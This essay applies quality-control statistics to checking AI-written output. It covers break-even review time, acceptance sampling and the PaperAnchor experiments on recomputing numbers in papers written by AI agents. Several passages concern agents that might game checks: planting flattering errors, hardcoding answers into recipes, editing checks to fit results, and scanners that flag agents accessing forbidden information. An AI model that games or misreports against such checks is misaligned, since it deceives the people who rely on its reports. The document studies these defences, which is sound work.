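Few organisations know $\kappa$ or $c$. Lijo proposes a simpler measure that needs neither, the break-even defect cost. It is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra defects that escape per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defects in every 100 tasks, the break-even defect cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool is worth using if an escaped defect loses the organisation less time than that.

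Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 0.245 more wrong answers each, which puts the break-even point at 47 minutes per wrong answer, about nine minutes longer than the task took without AI. GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that.

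The same division can compare a partial check with full review. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors in what they read, checking the fund's report with a program, a targeted check and a random sample saves about 27 hours and lets through about seven more errors than full review. The partial check is the better choice if the average extra error does less harm than losing about four hours of work.

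### Review time as a limit on the speedup from AI

The time people spend reviewing an AI's work limits how much faster it can make that work, however good the AI becomes. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), experts in 44 occupations judged AI output on 220 realistic tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as the expert. Reviewers preferred its draft to the human one 39 percent of the time.

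Suppose an expert reviews every draft and does the task from scratch whenever the draft isn't better than their own work would have been. The average time is $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404$, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup rises to 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, an older model whose drafts were better than the expert's work 12.5 percent of the time, trying one draft first took longer than working alone.

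Assuming that every losing draft must be redone from scratch is pessimistic, since many probably need only small repairs. Lijo therefore also calculates the speedup if repairs took no time. The expert would still spend 113.5 minutes waiting and reviewing, so the speedup can't exceed 404/113.5, or 3.56. The true figure for GPT-5 in this workflow lies between 1.12 and 3.56.

A perfect model with the same drafting time would also be limited to a speedup of 3.56, and one that answered instantly would reach only 3.7. Models newer than GPT-5 raise the speedup, but not past this limit. For example, if 80 percent of drafts were good enough and the expert redid the others, the speedup would be about 2.1. To exceed the limit, people have to review faster or review less. An expert who reviewed one draft in five and accepted the others unread could work up to 15 times as fast, which explains the appeal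 of partial checks. That figure doesn't account for the consequences of errors in the unread drafts.

The 109 minutes may overstate review time in everyday work, because the graders were seeing each task for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to speed up with practice. They also leave out the time normally spent reviewing the human expert's work, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the AI.

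### Several defects, invisible defects and unknown costs

Lijo's formulas assume at most one important defect per draft, and the fund's report has 20. If the defects are independent and the losses from them add up, replacing the probability $q$ with the expected number of defects adapts the formulas to this case. A reader who finds 80 percent of errors in a full review of 33 hours has a $\kappa$ of about 21 hours. If an escaped error wastes ten hours and a repair takes ten minutes, the best reading time is about 47 hours, which is enough for a full review and a second look at much of the report, and two errors still remain. If an escaped error wastes only two hours, the best time is 12 hours, far less than a full review, and 11 errors remain.

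Real defects often cluster. One misread table, for example, can produce six wrong figures. A sensible reader who finds one defect would look harder nearby, but Lijo's reader decides in advance how long to check. Lijo also considers a reader who stops at the first defect. In that version, 0.60 percent of drafts go out with a defect when the error rate is 30 percent, and 0.84 percent when it is 2 percent, so slightly more defective drafts go out when the model is better.

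The exponential search curve is harder to defend. When Lijo tried two other curves, the logarithmic rule failed and the rate of escaped defects was no longer constant. The conclusion about over-trust holds for any curve, as Lijo proves that believing in a lower error rate never leads to more checking or fewer escaped defects.

The exponential curve also implies that enough reading will find any defect, but some defects, such as omissions, may stay hidden however long the reader spends. Suppose reading can't reveal a fifth of defects, and the other numbers are as before. Then 2.85 percent of drafts go out with a defect when the error rate is 10 percent, compared with 1.25 percent when it is 2 percent. In this case a better AI model does reduce escaped defects, because it makes fewer of the errors that checking can't catch. Lijo's surprising result therefore applies best to defects that a patient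 reader would find.

For a short list of figures with a trusted source, the curve is wrong in the other direction, because the reader can check the whole list and know that every figure is right. Something close to Deming's all-or-none rule then applies again, although checking only some of the figures can still be worthwhile if the reader can guess which ones are likely to be wrong.

The formulas also require estimates of the error rate and the cost of an escaped defect. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited drafts with no failures to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. The cost may be only a guess, but a rough guess can be good enough for choosing a checking time. In Lijo's example, doubling $c$ adds only about 3.5 minutes to the optimal checking time.

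### Harm that falls on others or cannot be undone

Lijo counts the full cost of an escaped defect, whoever bears it, but a reviewer may count only their own share. Suppose the reviewer bears a tenth of the net cost, $c - R$, and a client bears the rest. Because the best checking time depends on $q$ multiplied by $c - R$, this reviewer checks for as long as one who over-trusts the AI tenfold. At a 10 percent error rate, they check for less than a minute, and the reviewer and client together lose 33.5 minutes a draft.

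The reviewer has to bear more of the cost, or someone who does bear it has to set the checking time. Western Electric's reason for making the shop responsible for the quality of its goods applies here. Better information about the AI's error rate would not help, since the reviewer already knows it.

Both models minimise average cost, which is a problem when harm is irreversible. Minimising the average makes sense for thousands of similar briefs, where the minutes saved on most of them can make up for an occasional mistake, but much less sense for a purchase that could ruin the fund, because a ruined fund can't benefit from the time it saved on other reports.

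Setting $c$ very high doesn't solve this. If $c$ rises a thousandfold, to 600,000 minutes (about five years of one person's work), the best checking time for a draft with a 10 percent error rate grows from 12 minutes to only 47. That result makes sense only if reading keeps finding defects at the same rate. If a reader can't detect a fifth of them, 2 percent of drafts will still contain one however long the reader spends, and the expected loss is at least 12,000 minutes a draft. With losses that large, the organisation needs to use a different kind of check, make the harm reversible, or not use the AI's draft.

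Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their speedup estimates leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work, they judged about 3 percent catastrophic, a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is at most 1.8 percent of all drafts. Skipping review saves 109 minutes a draft. If review caught all of these catastrophes and nothing else, skipping it would be worthwhile only if the average catastrophe did less harm than losing about 100 hours of an expert's time. A wrong diagnosis can easily do more harm than that, mostly to the patient.

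## Sampling theory: what a clean sample shows

Every rule in the cost models needs an error rate, which reviewers usually estimate by checking a random sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 59 AI-written briefs, chosen at random from a large number, and finds nothing wrong. If 5 percent of all the briefs were defective, the chance of drawing 59 sound ones would be $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8 percent, and at higher error rates it would be smaller. So either fewer than 5 percent of the briefs are defective, or the reviewer drew a clean sample that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. The sample therefore supports an error rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

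To rule out a defect rate $p$ in this way, the reviewer needs a clean sample of $n$ items, where

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

For a small error rate $p$, the number of clean drafts needed is close to $3/p$. By this formula, Lijo needed 352 clean drafts to show that checking isn't worth the time.

The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every defect in the sample. If the detection rate is $d$, the chance of noticing a defect in a random item is only $pd$, which takes the place of $p$. A reviewer who misses half the defects therefore needs about twice as many clean items:

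| Defect rate to rule out | Clean items needed if the reviewer finds every defect | Clean items needed if the reviewer finds half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At five minutes an item, the smallest of these samples takes about five hours and the largest about 500.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned their samples this way in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They examined transcripts of what AI agents did to find flaws in benchmarks, the standard tests of those agents. They assumed that people would notice 80 percent of the flaws and that an AI scanner would notice half. To rule out a 5 percent flaw rate, people would have to read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw, and a scanner about 120.

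The 95 percent figure describes the method, not any particular batch. If an AI system's batches are always 6 percent defective, about one in 39 will still yield a clean sample of 59, even though its defect rate is the same as the others'. A team that keeps submitting such batches will eventually get some accepted.

Finding one defect in 93 items supports the same claim as finding none in 59, but the reviewer has to choose between these rules before looking. A reviewer who accepts the batch if the first 59 items are clean, but checks 34 more after finding one defect in the hope of reaching one in 93, gives the batch a second chance to pass. This procedure will accept a batch with 5 percent defects 7.5 percent of the time.

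### Rules for accepting a batch

Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, turned this kind of arithmetic into a procedure for the factories that supplied the Bell telephone system. An inspector checks a random sample from a batch. If the number of defects is no higher than a limit fixed in advance, the inspector accepts the rest of the batch without checking it. If it is higher, the inspector checks every remaining item. Either way, the inspector corrects or replaces any defective items found.

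Dodge and Romig also say that the items in a batch should come from a common source and be made under the same essential conditions, so a factory should avoid mixing goods made from different raw materials or by different methods. For AI output, that presumably means one version of a model, one set of instructions and one kind of task.

Suppose a company applies a strict version of this procedure to batches of 1,000 AI-written product descriptions. It accepts a batch only if 59 randomly chosen descriptions are all sound. Otherwise it reads the whole batch and corrects every defect. If a share $p$ of the descriptions is defective, a batch passes with probability $(1-p)^{59}$, and 941 of its descriptions go out unread. Rejected batches go out clean. The average share of defective descriptions that customers see is therefore

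$$p\,(1-p)^{59} \times \frac{941}{1000}$$

This is the formula for average outgoing quality in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, applied to this case. It gives the following results:

| Defective descriptions | Batches accepted | Descriptions read per batch, on average | Defective descriptions that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 113 | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 300 | 0.35% |
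| 1% | 55% | 480 | 0.52% |
| 1.7% | 36% | 658 | 0.58% |
| 5% | 5% | 954 | 0.23% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 998 | 0.02% |

The escaped rate peaks near 0.58 percent, when about 1.7 percent of descriptions are defective. It is lower for better work, which has fewer defects to let through, and for worse work, which nearly always fails the sample, so people read all of it. The company can rely on this maximum without knowing the AI's error rate, which makes the procedure attractive for a system that changes often. The maximum depends on the sampling rule, and it is 3.7 percent in NIST's example, where an inspector samples 52 items from a batch of 10,000 and tolerates three defects.

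All of this assumes, as Dodge and Romig state, that the inspector never overlooks a defect. If the company's readers find only 80 percent of defects, and 5 percent of descriptions are defective, then 1.3 percent go out with a defect, almost six times the figure in the table. The escaped rate also no longer has a maximum. It keeps rising as the AI gets worse, because readers still miss a fifth of the defects when they read a rejected batch in full.

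Requiring a sample with no defects can also mean more inspection work. Dodge and Romig compare several rules for batches of 1,000, all of which limit the chance of accepting a batch with 3 percent defects to one in ten. Under each rule, a batch that fails is inspected in full. Suppose the factory's normal defect rate is 0.45 percent. If the inspector samples 75 items and allows no defects, 29 percent of normal batches fail, and the inspector checks an average of 340 items per batch. If the inspector samples 170 and allows up to two defects, only 4 percent fail, and the average drops to 205.

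### Mood's result on stable processes

If a process is stable, a clean sample doesn't make the rest of the batch any less likely to contain defects, which is why Deming saw little use for acceptance sampling in such cases. Alexander Mood published the theorem behind this in *On the Dependence of Sampling Inspection Plans Upon Population Distributions* (1943). Puntel recounts in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (1995) that Deming was relying on it by 1950.

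Suppose each product description has a 1 percent chance of being defective, independently of the others. The number of defects in the 59 sampled descriptions then doesn't affect the number in the other 941, so accepted and rejected batches both have an average of 9.4 defects outside the sample.

The company's procedure still cuts the defect rate from 1 percent to 0.52 percent, but only because people read 48 percent of the descriptions. They could have removed as many defects, on average, by reading a random 48 percent and ignoring the acceptance rule. The same is true in every row of the table.

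Sampling becomes far more useful when quality varies between batches. Suppose nine batches in ten are 0.1 percent defective, and the tenth, perhaps written after someone changed the instructions, is 10 percent defective. The average is 1.09 percent, about the same as before, but the bad batches almost always fail and the good ones usually pass. The company removes more than 90 percent of the defects by reading 20 percent of the descriptions. In a stable process with the same average, it would read 51 percent of the descriptions to remove the same share of the defects.

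Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, interprets the Dodge–Romig tables as a way to protect against outliers, the batches a factory makes while something has gone wrong. If the factory always ran at its normal, acceptable defect rate, it should accept every batch without inspection. In Hald's experience, every process goes wrong sooner or later, and ordinary quality usually varies from batch to batch as well.

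Hald also found that the sample size need not be exact. For large batches of varying quality, sampling half or twice the best number of items raises avoidable costs by at most about 14 percent. Slightly wrong numbers do less harm than the wrong model of the problem.

Puntel, who was advising a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, doubts that Mood's result settles the matter against sampling. Deming's all-or-none rule needs an up-to-date defect rate, which requires inspecting items. Critics of acceptance sampling prefer control charts, but these use samples too, and Puntel argues that Mood's result counts equally against them.

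This last objection seems weaker. A control chart tracks the process, and a sample is good evidence about the process's defect rate when nobody knows that rate, which is why the 59 clean briefs were informative. Mood's result applies once the rate is given, and checking some items then provides no further information about the others.

### One long document

A company that publishes thousands of product descriptions can usually tolerate a few bad ones, and more in a larger batch, so it can judge the batch by its error rate. Finding no errors in a random sample of 59 items supports a rate below 5 percent, whether the batch contains a thousand items or a million. But a reader who relies on one long report often wants it to contain no wrong claims. If exactly one claim is wrong, a reviewer who checks a random half of the claims has a 50 percent chance of finding it, and would have to check 95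 percent of them to be 95 percent sure of finding it.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate the predictive value of a pass for such a document. Suppose it makes $n$ claims. Before any check, the reader believes with probability $p$ that all of them are right, and otherwise expects $f$ of them to be false or unsupported. A reviewer checks $b$ claims at random, and the document passes if all $b$ are right. A sound document always passes. A bad one passes only if every false claim is among the $n - b$ that nobody checked, which happens with probability

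$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

With two false claims, this is $\frac{(n-b)(n-b-1)}{n(n-1)}$. Among all documents, a share $p$ are sound and pass, and a share $(1-p)q$ are bad and pass. The predictive value of a pass is the sound share of those that pass:

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}$$

If a document is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims, a reviewer who checks half the claims will miss both false ones in a bad document about a quarter of the time. For every 100 sound documents that pass, about 25 bad ones pass too, so the predictive value of a pass is about 100/125, or 0.8. Reaching 0.8 takes five checks in a document of ten claims, but 40 in a document of 80. Reaching 0.9 takes seven checks in the shorter document and 53 in the longer one. A reviewer who always checks five claims gets a predictive value of 0.82 for the shorter document but only 0.53 for the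 longer one, barely above the 0.5 expected with no check.

The fund's report is longer still, with 400 claims. If the approver thinks it equally likely that all of them are right or that two are wrong, a clean check of 40 raises the probability that the report is sound from 0.5 to only 0.55. Reaching 0.8 would take 200 checks. A clean check of 40 is much stronger evidence against 20 wrong claims, because a report with that many would pass only about one time in nine. A few scattered errors are the hardest to rule out. If the AI adds more correct claims around them and the number of checks stays the same, the report is more likely to pass, and passing is weaker evidence that it is sound.

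The required predictive value depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak compare the value $V$ of accepting a sound document with the loss $L$ from accepting a bad one. Accepting after a pass makes sense if the predictive value is at least $L/(V+L)$. If a bad report would cost the fund nine times as much as a sound one is worth, the required value is 0.9. With the same prior odds and two possible errors, reaching that value requires checking 267 of the 400 claims.

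Bańka and Chudziak tested their formulas on claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset that labels each claim as supported or not by evidence from text and tables. They built artificial documents from these claims, 1,000 sound and 1,000 bad for each combination of settings, and simulated drawing 20 random samples from each document. With two false claims per bad document and five claims checked per sample, bad documents passed 22 percent of the time when they contained ten claims and 88 percent when they contained 80. The predictive value of a pass, meaning the share of passes that came from sound documents, fell from 0.82 to 0.53. When a fifth of the claims in bad documents were false at every length, it fell only to 0.76.

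The results agree closely with the formulas, and it's hard to see how they could have come out differently. The simulated checker used the dataset's own labels, so it never made a mistake, and it chose claims at random, as the formulas assume. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how well the formulas describe documents that an AI system wrote or reviewers who can be wrong. Bańka and Chudziak leave both for later work.

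Reviewers who miss errors lower the predictive value. If they notice 80 percent of the false claims they look at, checking five claims in a ten-claim document gives a predictive value of about 0.75 instead of 0.82. If they notice only half, they have to check every claim to reach 0.8, however long the document is.

The prior odds matter at least as much, and giving every document even odds of being perfect, whatever its length, favors long ones. If each claim has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a document of ten claims is perfect 90 percent of the time and one of 80 claims only 45 percent. Mood's result then applies within the document, so a clean check of 40 claims in the fund's report gives no information about the other 360. The chance that those are all right is $0.99^{360}$, or 2.7 percent, compared with 55 percent after the same check under even prior odds.

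### When clean samples mislead

Small samples give little protection against rare, severe defects, which are the ones people worry about most. According to figures from Patwardhan and colleagues, up to 1.8 percent of GPT-5's drafts were catastrophic. At that rate, a random sample of 59 drafts contains no catastrophe about a third of the time. To show that fewer than one output in 10,000 could seriously injure someone, a company needs about 30,000 clean checks, and the system may not produce that many outputs before the next version replaces it.

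The formulas assume that errors are independent, but AI systems often repeat a mistake. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn competition mathematics problems into small programs, each of which can generate many new versions of a problem with answers. Experts worked through 209 new versions and found no errors. If the 209 are independent, the error rate is below 1.4 percent at 95 percent confidence. But they came from only 149 programs, and a mistake in one program could cause errors in every version it generates. Counting each program once raises the bound to 2.0 percent.

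The bound hardly moved because no program supplied more than two of the versions. If all 209 had come from ten programs, counting each program once would have given a bound of 26 percent. A reviewer who samples 59 claims from three AI-written reports has a similar problem, because one misread table or bad instruction can affect dozens of claims.

**Changes of task or model.** Cheng and colleagues also show how poorly a clean sample can carry over to a different task. The 209 versions changed the numbers, names or wording of a problem but kept the calculation. The same model also wrote 2,299 harder problems by changing the calculation, and the experts initially accepted only 75 percent of them. Most of the rest were usable after repairs. The first audit gave no reason to expect this. A change of model can have the same effect, so a team that switches to a new version every month needs a new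 sample every month.

**Non-random selection.** Dodge and Romig describe drawing a sample by mixing numbered chips in a bowl. Reviewers in a hurry may instead take the first items on the list, or the short ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are defective, and all 50 are among the 200 longest. A reviewer who samples only from the other 800 will always get a clean sample, however many reports they read.

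### Getting more out of a sample

If quality is likely to differ within a batch, Dodge and Romig recommend drawing a random subsample from each part in proportion to its size, which statisticians call stratified sampling. For the 1,000 reports, 12 of the 59 checks would go to the 200 longest. Since a quarter of those 200 are defective, the chance that the 12 checks find no defect is about 3 percent. But a separate guarantee for each kind of work needs a full-sized sample of each kind. Showing that the defect rate is below 5 percent for summaries, translations and contracts separately takes 59 clean items of each.

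Reviewers can also sample suspicious items at a higher rate, provided they correct for it afterwards. Mohl and colleagues had AI scanners flag transcripts that seemed to show a flaw. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and weighted each checked transcript by the number it represented.

Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. A reviewer checks 50 of the flagged outputs and finds 20 defects, then checks 50 of the other 900 and finds one. Each flagged output in the sample represents two, and each unflagged one represents 18. The estimate is therefore $20 \times 2 + 1 \times 18 = 58$ defective outputs, or 5.8 percent. Without these weights, the reviewer would have reported 21 percent. The weighted estimate still has a weakness, because the single defect found among the unflagged outputs accounts for almost a third of it.

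Sampling flagged transcripts more heavily helps most when defects are rare, but it may not be enough. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws of each kind to measure how many the scanners catch. If one transcript in ten has a given flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100. Even with the heavier sampling, the researchers fell short, and their estimates have wide margins of error.

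Sequential plans save work by stopping early when the result is clear. In Dodge and Romig's double sampling, an inspector takes a second sample before deciding if the first is borderline. A plan for the product descriptions could start with 66 checks. The company accepts the batch if all 66 are sound and reads the whole batch if two or more are defective. If exactly one is defective, it checks another 39 and accepts the batch only if all 39 are sound.

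The risk of accepting a batch with 5 percent defects is still just under 5 percent, because the samples are larger than the 59 and 34 in the earlier example. But when only 0.5 percent of descriptions are defective, the company now accepts 91 percent of batches instead of 74 percent. It reads an average of about 154 descriptions per batch, down from 300. With a fully sequential plan, the company would decide after every item whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue sampling.

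**Prediction-powered inference** combines many cheap AI judgments with a few human ones. An AI judge labels a large number of outputs as sound or defective. People label a smaller random sample, and the judge labels that sample too, which shows how far the judge's error rate is off on average. The estimate is

$$\text{judge's defect rate on the large set} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{judge's label)}$$

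where a label is 1 for a defective output and 0 for a sound one.

Suppose the judge flags 6.4 percent of 10,000 outputs. In a separate random sample of 400, people find 20 defects. The judge flags 18 of those and six sound outputs, for a total of 24. That is four more than people found, or one percent of the sample, so the corrected estimate is 5.4 percent. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 points from the 400 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 850 outputs to get the same precision.

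The gain depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge had caught 16 of the 20 defects and wrongly flagged 16 sound outputs, the margin would be slightly wider than without the judge. The estimate would still be right on average, because the human labels correct for the judge's mistakes.

Without that correction, adding more AI judgments can make a wrong answer more precise. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, for access to information that the agent wasn't supposed to have, even though looking for such information is part of the task. Individual scanners caught between 17 and 93 percent of the flaws that people confirmed, depending on the scanner and the kind of flaw.

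The human labels must also be correct, and preferably independent of the judge's. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, the people grading the transcripts could see the scanners' reports. This may have helped them find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but it may also have led them to repeat some of the scanners' mistakes. Reweighting cannot correct an error that both the graders and the scanner made.

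## Experiments on checking AI output against known-good sources

A random sample will usually miss a single wrong figure in a long report. A program that compares every figure with a known-good source can catch it if the source is suitable. For example, the investment fund could check the revenue figure in its report against the company's filing, last year's report, or the notes the AI system made while reading the filing.

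The notes come from the same system as the report, so they are not independent. Last year's report is independent but out of date. The filing is independent and current, but it doesn't cover everything in the report, such as whether the largest customer can leave before 2030. The program should list claims like this as unchecked, because an approver who sees no errors may otherwise assume the program checked them.

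The fund also needs a clear rule for what counts as a match. If the filing gives revenue of \$412.6 million, "\$413 million" is correctly rounded and "\$421.6 million" is wrong. "Over \$400 million" is true, but a program that compares digits will reject it. Somebody has to sort out such false alarms, but a looser rule lets more errors through. Even an exact match doesn't prove that the work is valid, since a system can reach the right answer by a faulty method.

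### Looking up, recomputing and checking citations

The simplest check looks up the printed value in the source. This works for figures the writer copied but fails for figures the writer calculated, such as a three-year growth rate, because these may not appear in any filing. In a large source, a lookup also passes some wrong numbers by coincidence, and it may miss a real number in the wrong place. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) cites work by Alfaqeeh and colleagues on papers written by AI agents. Most of the unsupported numbers in those papers were real values from the agents' own files, but in the wrong place.

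Recomputation repeats the calculation from the raw data. It can check new figures as well as copied ones, but the checker has to know which calculation the writer meant.

A checker can find some errors without an outside source by testing whether the printed numbers are consistent with each other. The GRIM test does this for averages in psychology papers. If 28 people answer a question with whole numbers, the average can be 3.46 (97/28) or 3.50 (98/28), but not 3.48. The test would still pass 3.46 if the true average were 3.50.

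A citation check has to establish that the cited work exists and that it supports the sentence. To check that the work exists, a program searches a catalogue for the title, then compares the authors and year with those in the citation. This catches invented references, including the ones that lawyers have submitted to courts. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, announced in January 2026 that it had found 100 hallucinations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

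Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder to automate. The program has to get the full text, find the relevant passage, and judge whether it supports the claim. A language model can judge this, but the check then depends on how well a second AI system interprets the text. Suppose the fund's report states that the largest customer cannot leave before 2030 and cites clause 14 of the contract. If clause 14 supports the claim, a check limited to that clause will pass it, even if clause 22 lets the customer leave when the company changes owner, which is what the fund is planning.

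### How PaperAnchor checks a number

Nguyen and Bagci of Northwestern University built PaperAnchor for AI agents that write research papers from a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and results. Such an agent may revise a draft many times, and an accuracy of 81.8 percent in the data can accidentally become 84.8 percent in the text.

For each number it adds or changes, the agent also writes a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the number from the raw data, and a one-line description of what the recipe computes. A recipe for a model's accuracy might open the results file, select the relevant tests, and divide the correct answers by the total. PaperAnchor takes a snapshot of the repository before the writing session starts, and a program reruns the recipes against it. A number passes if it meets three rules:

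1. The recipe's unrounded result rounds to the printed number.
2. The recipe reads at least one file from outside the paper's own folder, and every file it reads is unchanged since the snapshot. Prose notes are not allowed.
3. The recipe neither contains the printed number nor calls a rounding function.

If the printed number is $v$, with $d$ decimals, and the recipe returns $r$, the first rule requires

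$$|r - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$$

A recipe that returns 81.8421 therefore supports "81.8" but not "84.8".

The second rule stops the agent from citing a data file it created itself and excludes notes that may have gone out of date. The third rule stops the agent from typing the answer into the recipe. A number without a recipe fails, although the program ignores whole numbers below 10, which are mostly counts and section numbers.

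When a number fails its check, the agent receives the recipe's result. It is instructed to confirm first that the recipe computes what the sentence claims, and then to change the number, never the recipe.

The program can't do that first step itself. One agent wrote that there were 14 data series, and its recipe also counted 14, so the number passed. The correct count was 12, because two of the series were variants of others. A person or a second model could catch this kind of error by comparing the recipe's description with the sentence.

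### Errors found by each check

AI writing systems often rely on an AI reviewer to judge each draft. To test whether such reviewers notice wrong numbers, Nguyen and Bagci altered 60 recent research papers in four ways. One version had a single wrong number that contradicted the rest of the paper, another had five, a third left out the same five numbers, and a fourth had no experiments or tables. Three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, from smallest to largest) wrote 1,374 reviews.

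When a paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, that is less than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. Haiku's scores didn't fall even when the experiments and tables were removed. The nine-in-ten figure may overstate how often reviewers noticed errors, since a review can repeat a wrong number in its summary without the reviewer noticing that it is wrong.

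The models did much better when they had a correct copy to compare against. In a pilot with 220 judgements, they saw the original and the version with five errors side by side, and preferred the original in 88 to 94 percent of pairs. An approver rarely has a correct copy of a new report, but can use the raw data for much of the same checking.

The main comparison of checks used errors that agents made on their own. Haiku and Sonnet revised papers based on 10 repositories, producing 40 drafts with 1,192 new or changed numbers. Nguyen and Bagci drew 300 of these at random. Sonnet and Opus each audited all 300 from the raw data, without seeing the recipes, and agreed that 13 (about 4 percent) were wrong.

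Each draft had about 30 such numbers. At that rate, if errors are independent, only about a quarter of drafts would have no errors in these numbers.

A member of the research team then recomputed 122 of the 300 numbers by hand, without seeing the models' verdicts. These included every number that either model had marked wrong or PaperAnchor had flagged, plus 76 that had passed every check. The hand check found 16 errors, most small and plausible. One agent reported 48 successes in 200 attempts as "48 points" instead of 24. Another rounded a change of −3.05 percent to −3.0.

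| Check | Errors caught, of 16 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of stored values | 3 | 8 |
| PaperAnchor's recomputation | 14 | 27 |
| Sonnet audit, asked only to flag errors | 4 | 0 |
| Opus audit, flagging numbers at least 50% likely to be wrong | 9 | 3 |
| Opus audit with a lower cutoff | 12 | 10 |
| Recomputation and the Opus audit with the lower cutoff | 16 | 31 |

Lookup did badly because the agents had mostly calculated new results, which were not stored anywhere. In a separate test on realistic edits, more than 80% of the numbers that lookup flagged came from correct new analyses.

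Recomputation missed only two errors, both in numbers whose recipes calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. If recomputation removed the same share of errors from every draft, the chance that a draft's new numbers were all correct would rise from about a quarter to 85 percent. The Opus audit missed other errors, including rounding slips and errors in numbers it never listed, so the two checks are worth combining.

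Two-thirds of the flags raised by recomputation were false alarms. An agent can deal with these with fairly little effort, but a human approver who has to investigate 41 flags to find 14 errors may start to dismiss the flags.

The detection rate of 14 in 16 may also be too high, because nobody hand-checked another 93 numbers that had passed recomputation and both audits. The 76 clean results make many errors among those 93 unlikely, but they don't rule out four at 95 percent confidence. If there were four, recomputation would have caught 14 of 20 errors, or 70 percent.

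Nguyen and Bagci also found that an auditor shouldn't see the recipes, because an auditor who starts from the writer's reasoning can't check it independently. In an earlier audit, an auditor who could read the recipes reported 40 errors. A second, blind audit reached different conclusions on 17 of them. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had trusted a recipe that calculated the wrong quantity.

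### Optional checks, automatic checks and final gates

A good check helps only if somebody uses it. Nguyen and Bagci therefore planted 138 errors in 24 papers, up to six in each. Four of the six made the paper's own method look 6 to 13 percent better, and the other two changed a last digit. Sonnet then revised each paper in response to an AI review, with one of seven arrangements for checking numbers:

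| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| PaperAnchor available if the agent runs it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusal of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Opus audit of the finished paper, then a second writing session | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
| Automatic check, with a message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
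| Automatic check that refuses bad edits | 0 | 19.9 |
| Program fills in numbers from the recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

All three automatic versions of PaperAnchor removed every planted error. The optional version used the same program and rules but did hardly better than no check. It ran only when Sonnet called it, and Sonnet probably rarely called it, since it took slightly fewer turns than it did with no check.

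Two other models did better than Sonnet with the optional check. Haiku left about one planted error in seven uncorrected and Opus left none, but both took five to six times as many turns. Nguyen and Bagci didn't record whether either model ran the check, and didn't test them without it, so the extra turns may explain the difference.

The random refusals show that interrupting the agent isn't enough. Refusing bad edits also had no advantage over sending a message, and it took more than twice as many turns. This was true even in a version of the experiment where a note from the "lead author" told Sonnet not to weaken the paper's main results. With either automatic check, Sonnet still corrected every flattering error and never changed a recipe to fit a wrong number. An agent whose training had rewarded it for protecting results would be a harder test.

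Recipes also changed what the agents wrote. Sonnet added about 31 new numbers to each paper with no check, but only 10 to 13 when it had to write recipes. Nguyen and Bagci think this is a good tradeoff for a results section, but a fund that wanted more analysis might disagree.

A check at the final gate can still remove most errors, as the Opus audit of the finished paper left only three of the 138. But it was more expensive, and it led the writer to change 14 numbers that were correct according to their recipes. Thirteen of those changes came from a single dispute about which models to count.

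Nguyen and Bagci didn't test a setup that recomputes the numbers only at the end, and it might work just as well if the results went back to the writer. But the program at the gate would need the recipes, because without them it has to guess which stored value each number in the finished text refers to. When Nguyen and Bagci shifted every decimal number in a paper, most of the wrong numbers still had a plausible match somewhere in the repository. The fund should therefore require the AI system to record the page and calculation behind each figure while it writes, and refuse a report that lacks these records. The approver can then rerun the calculations at the gate.

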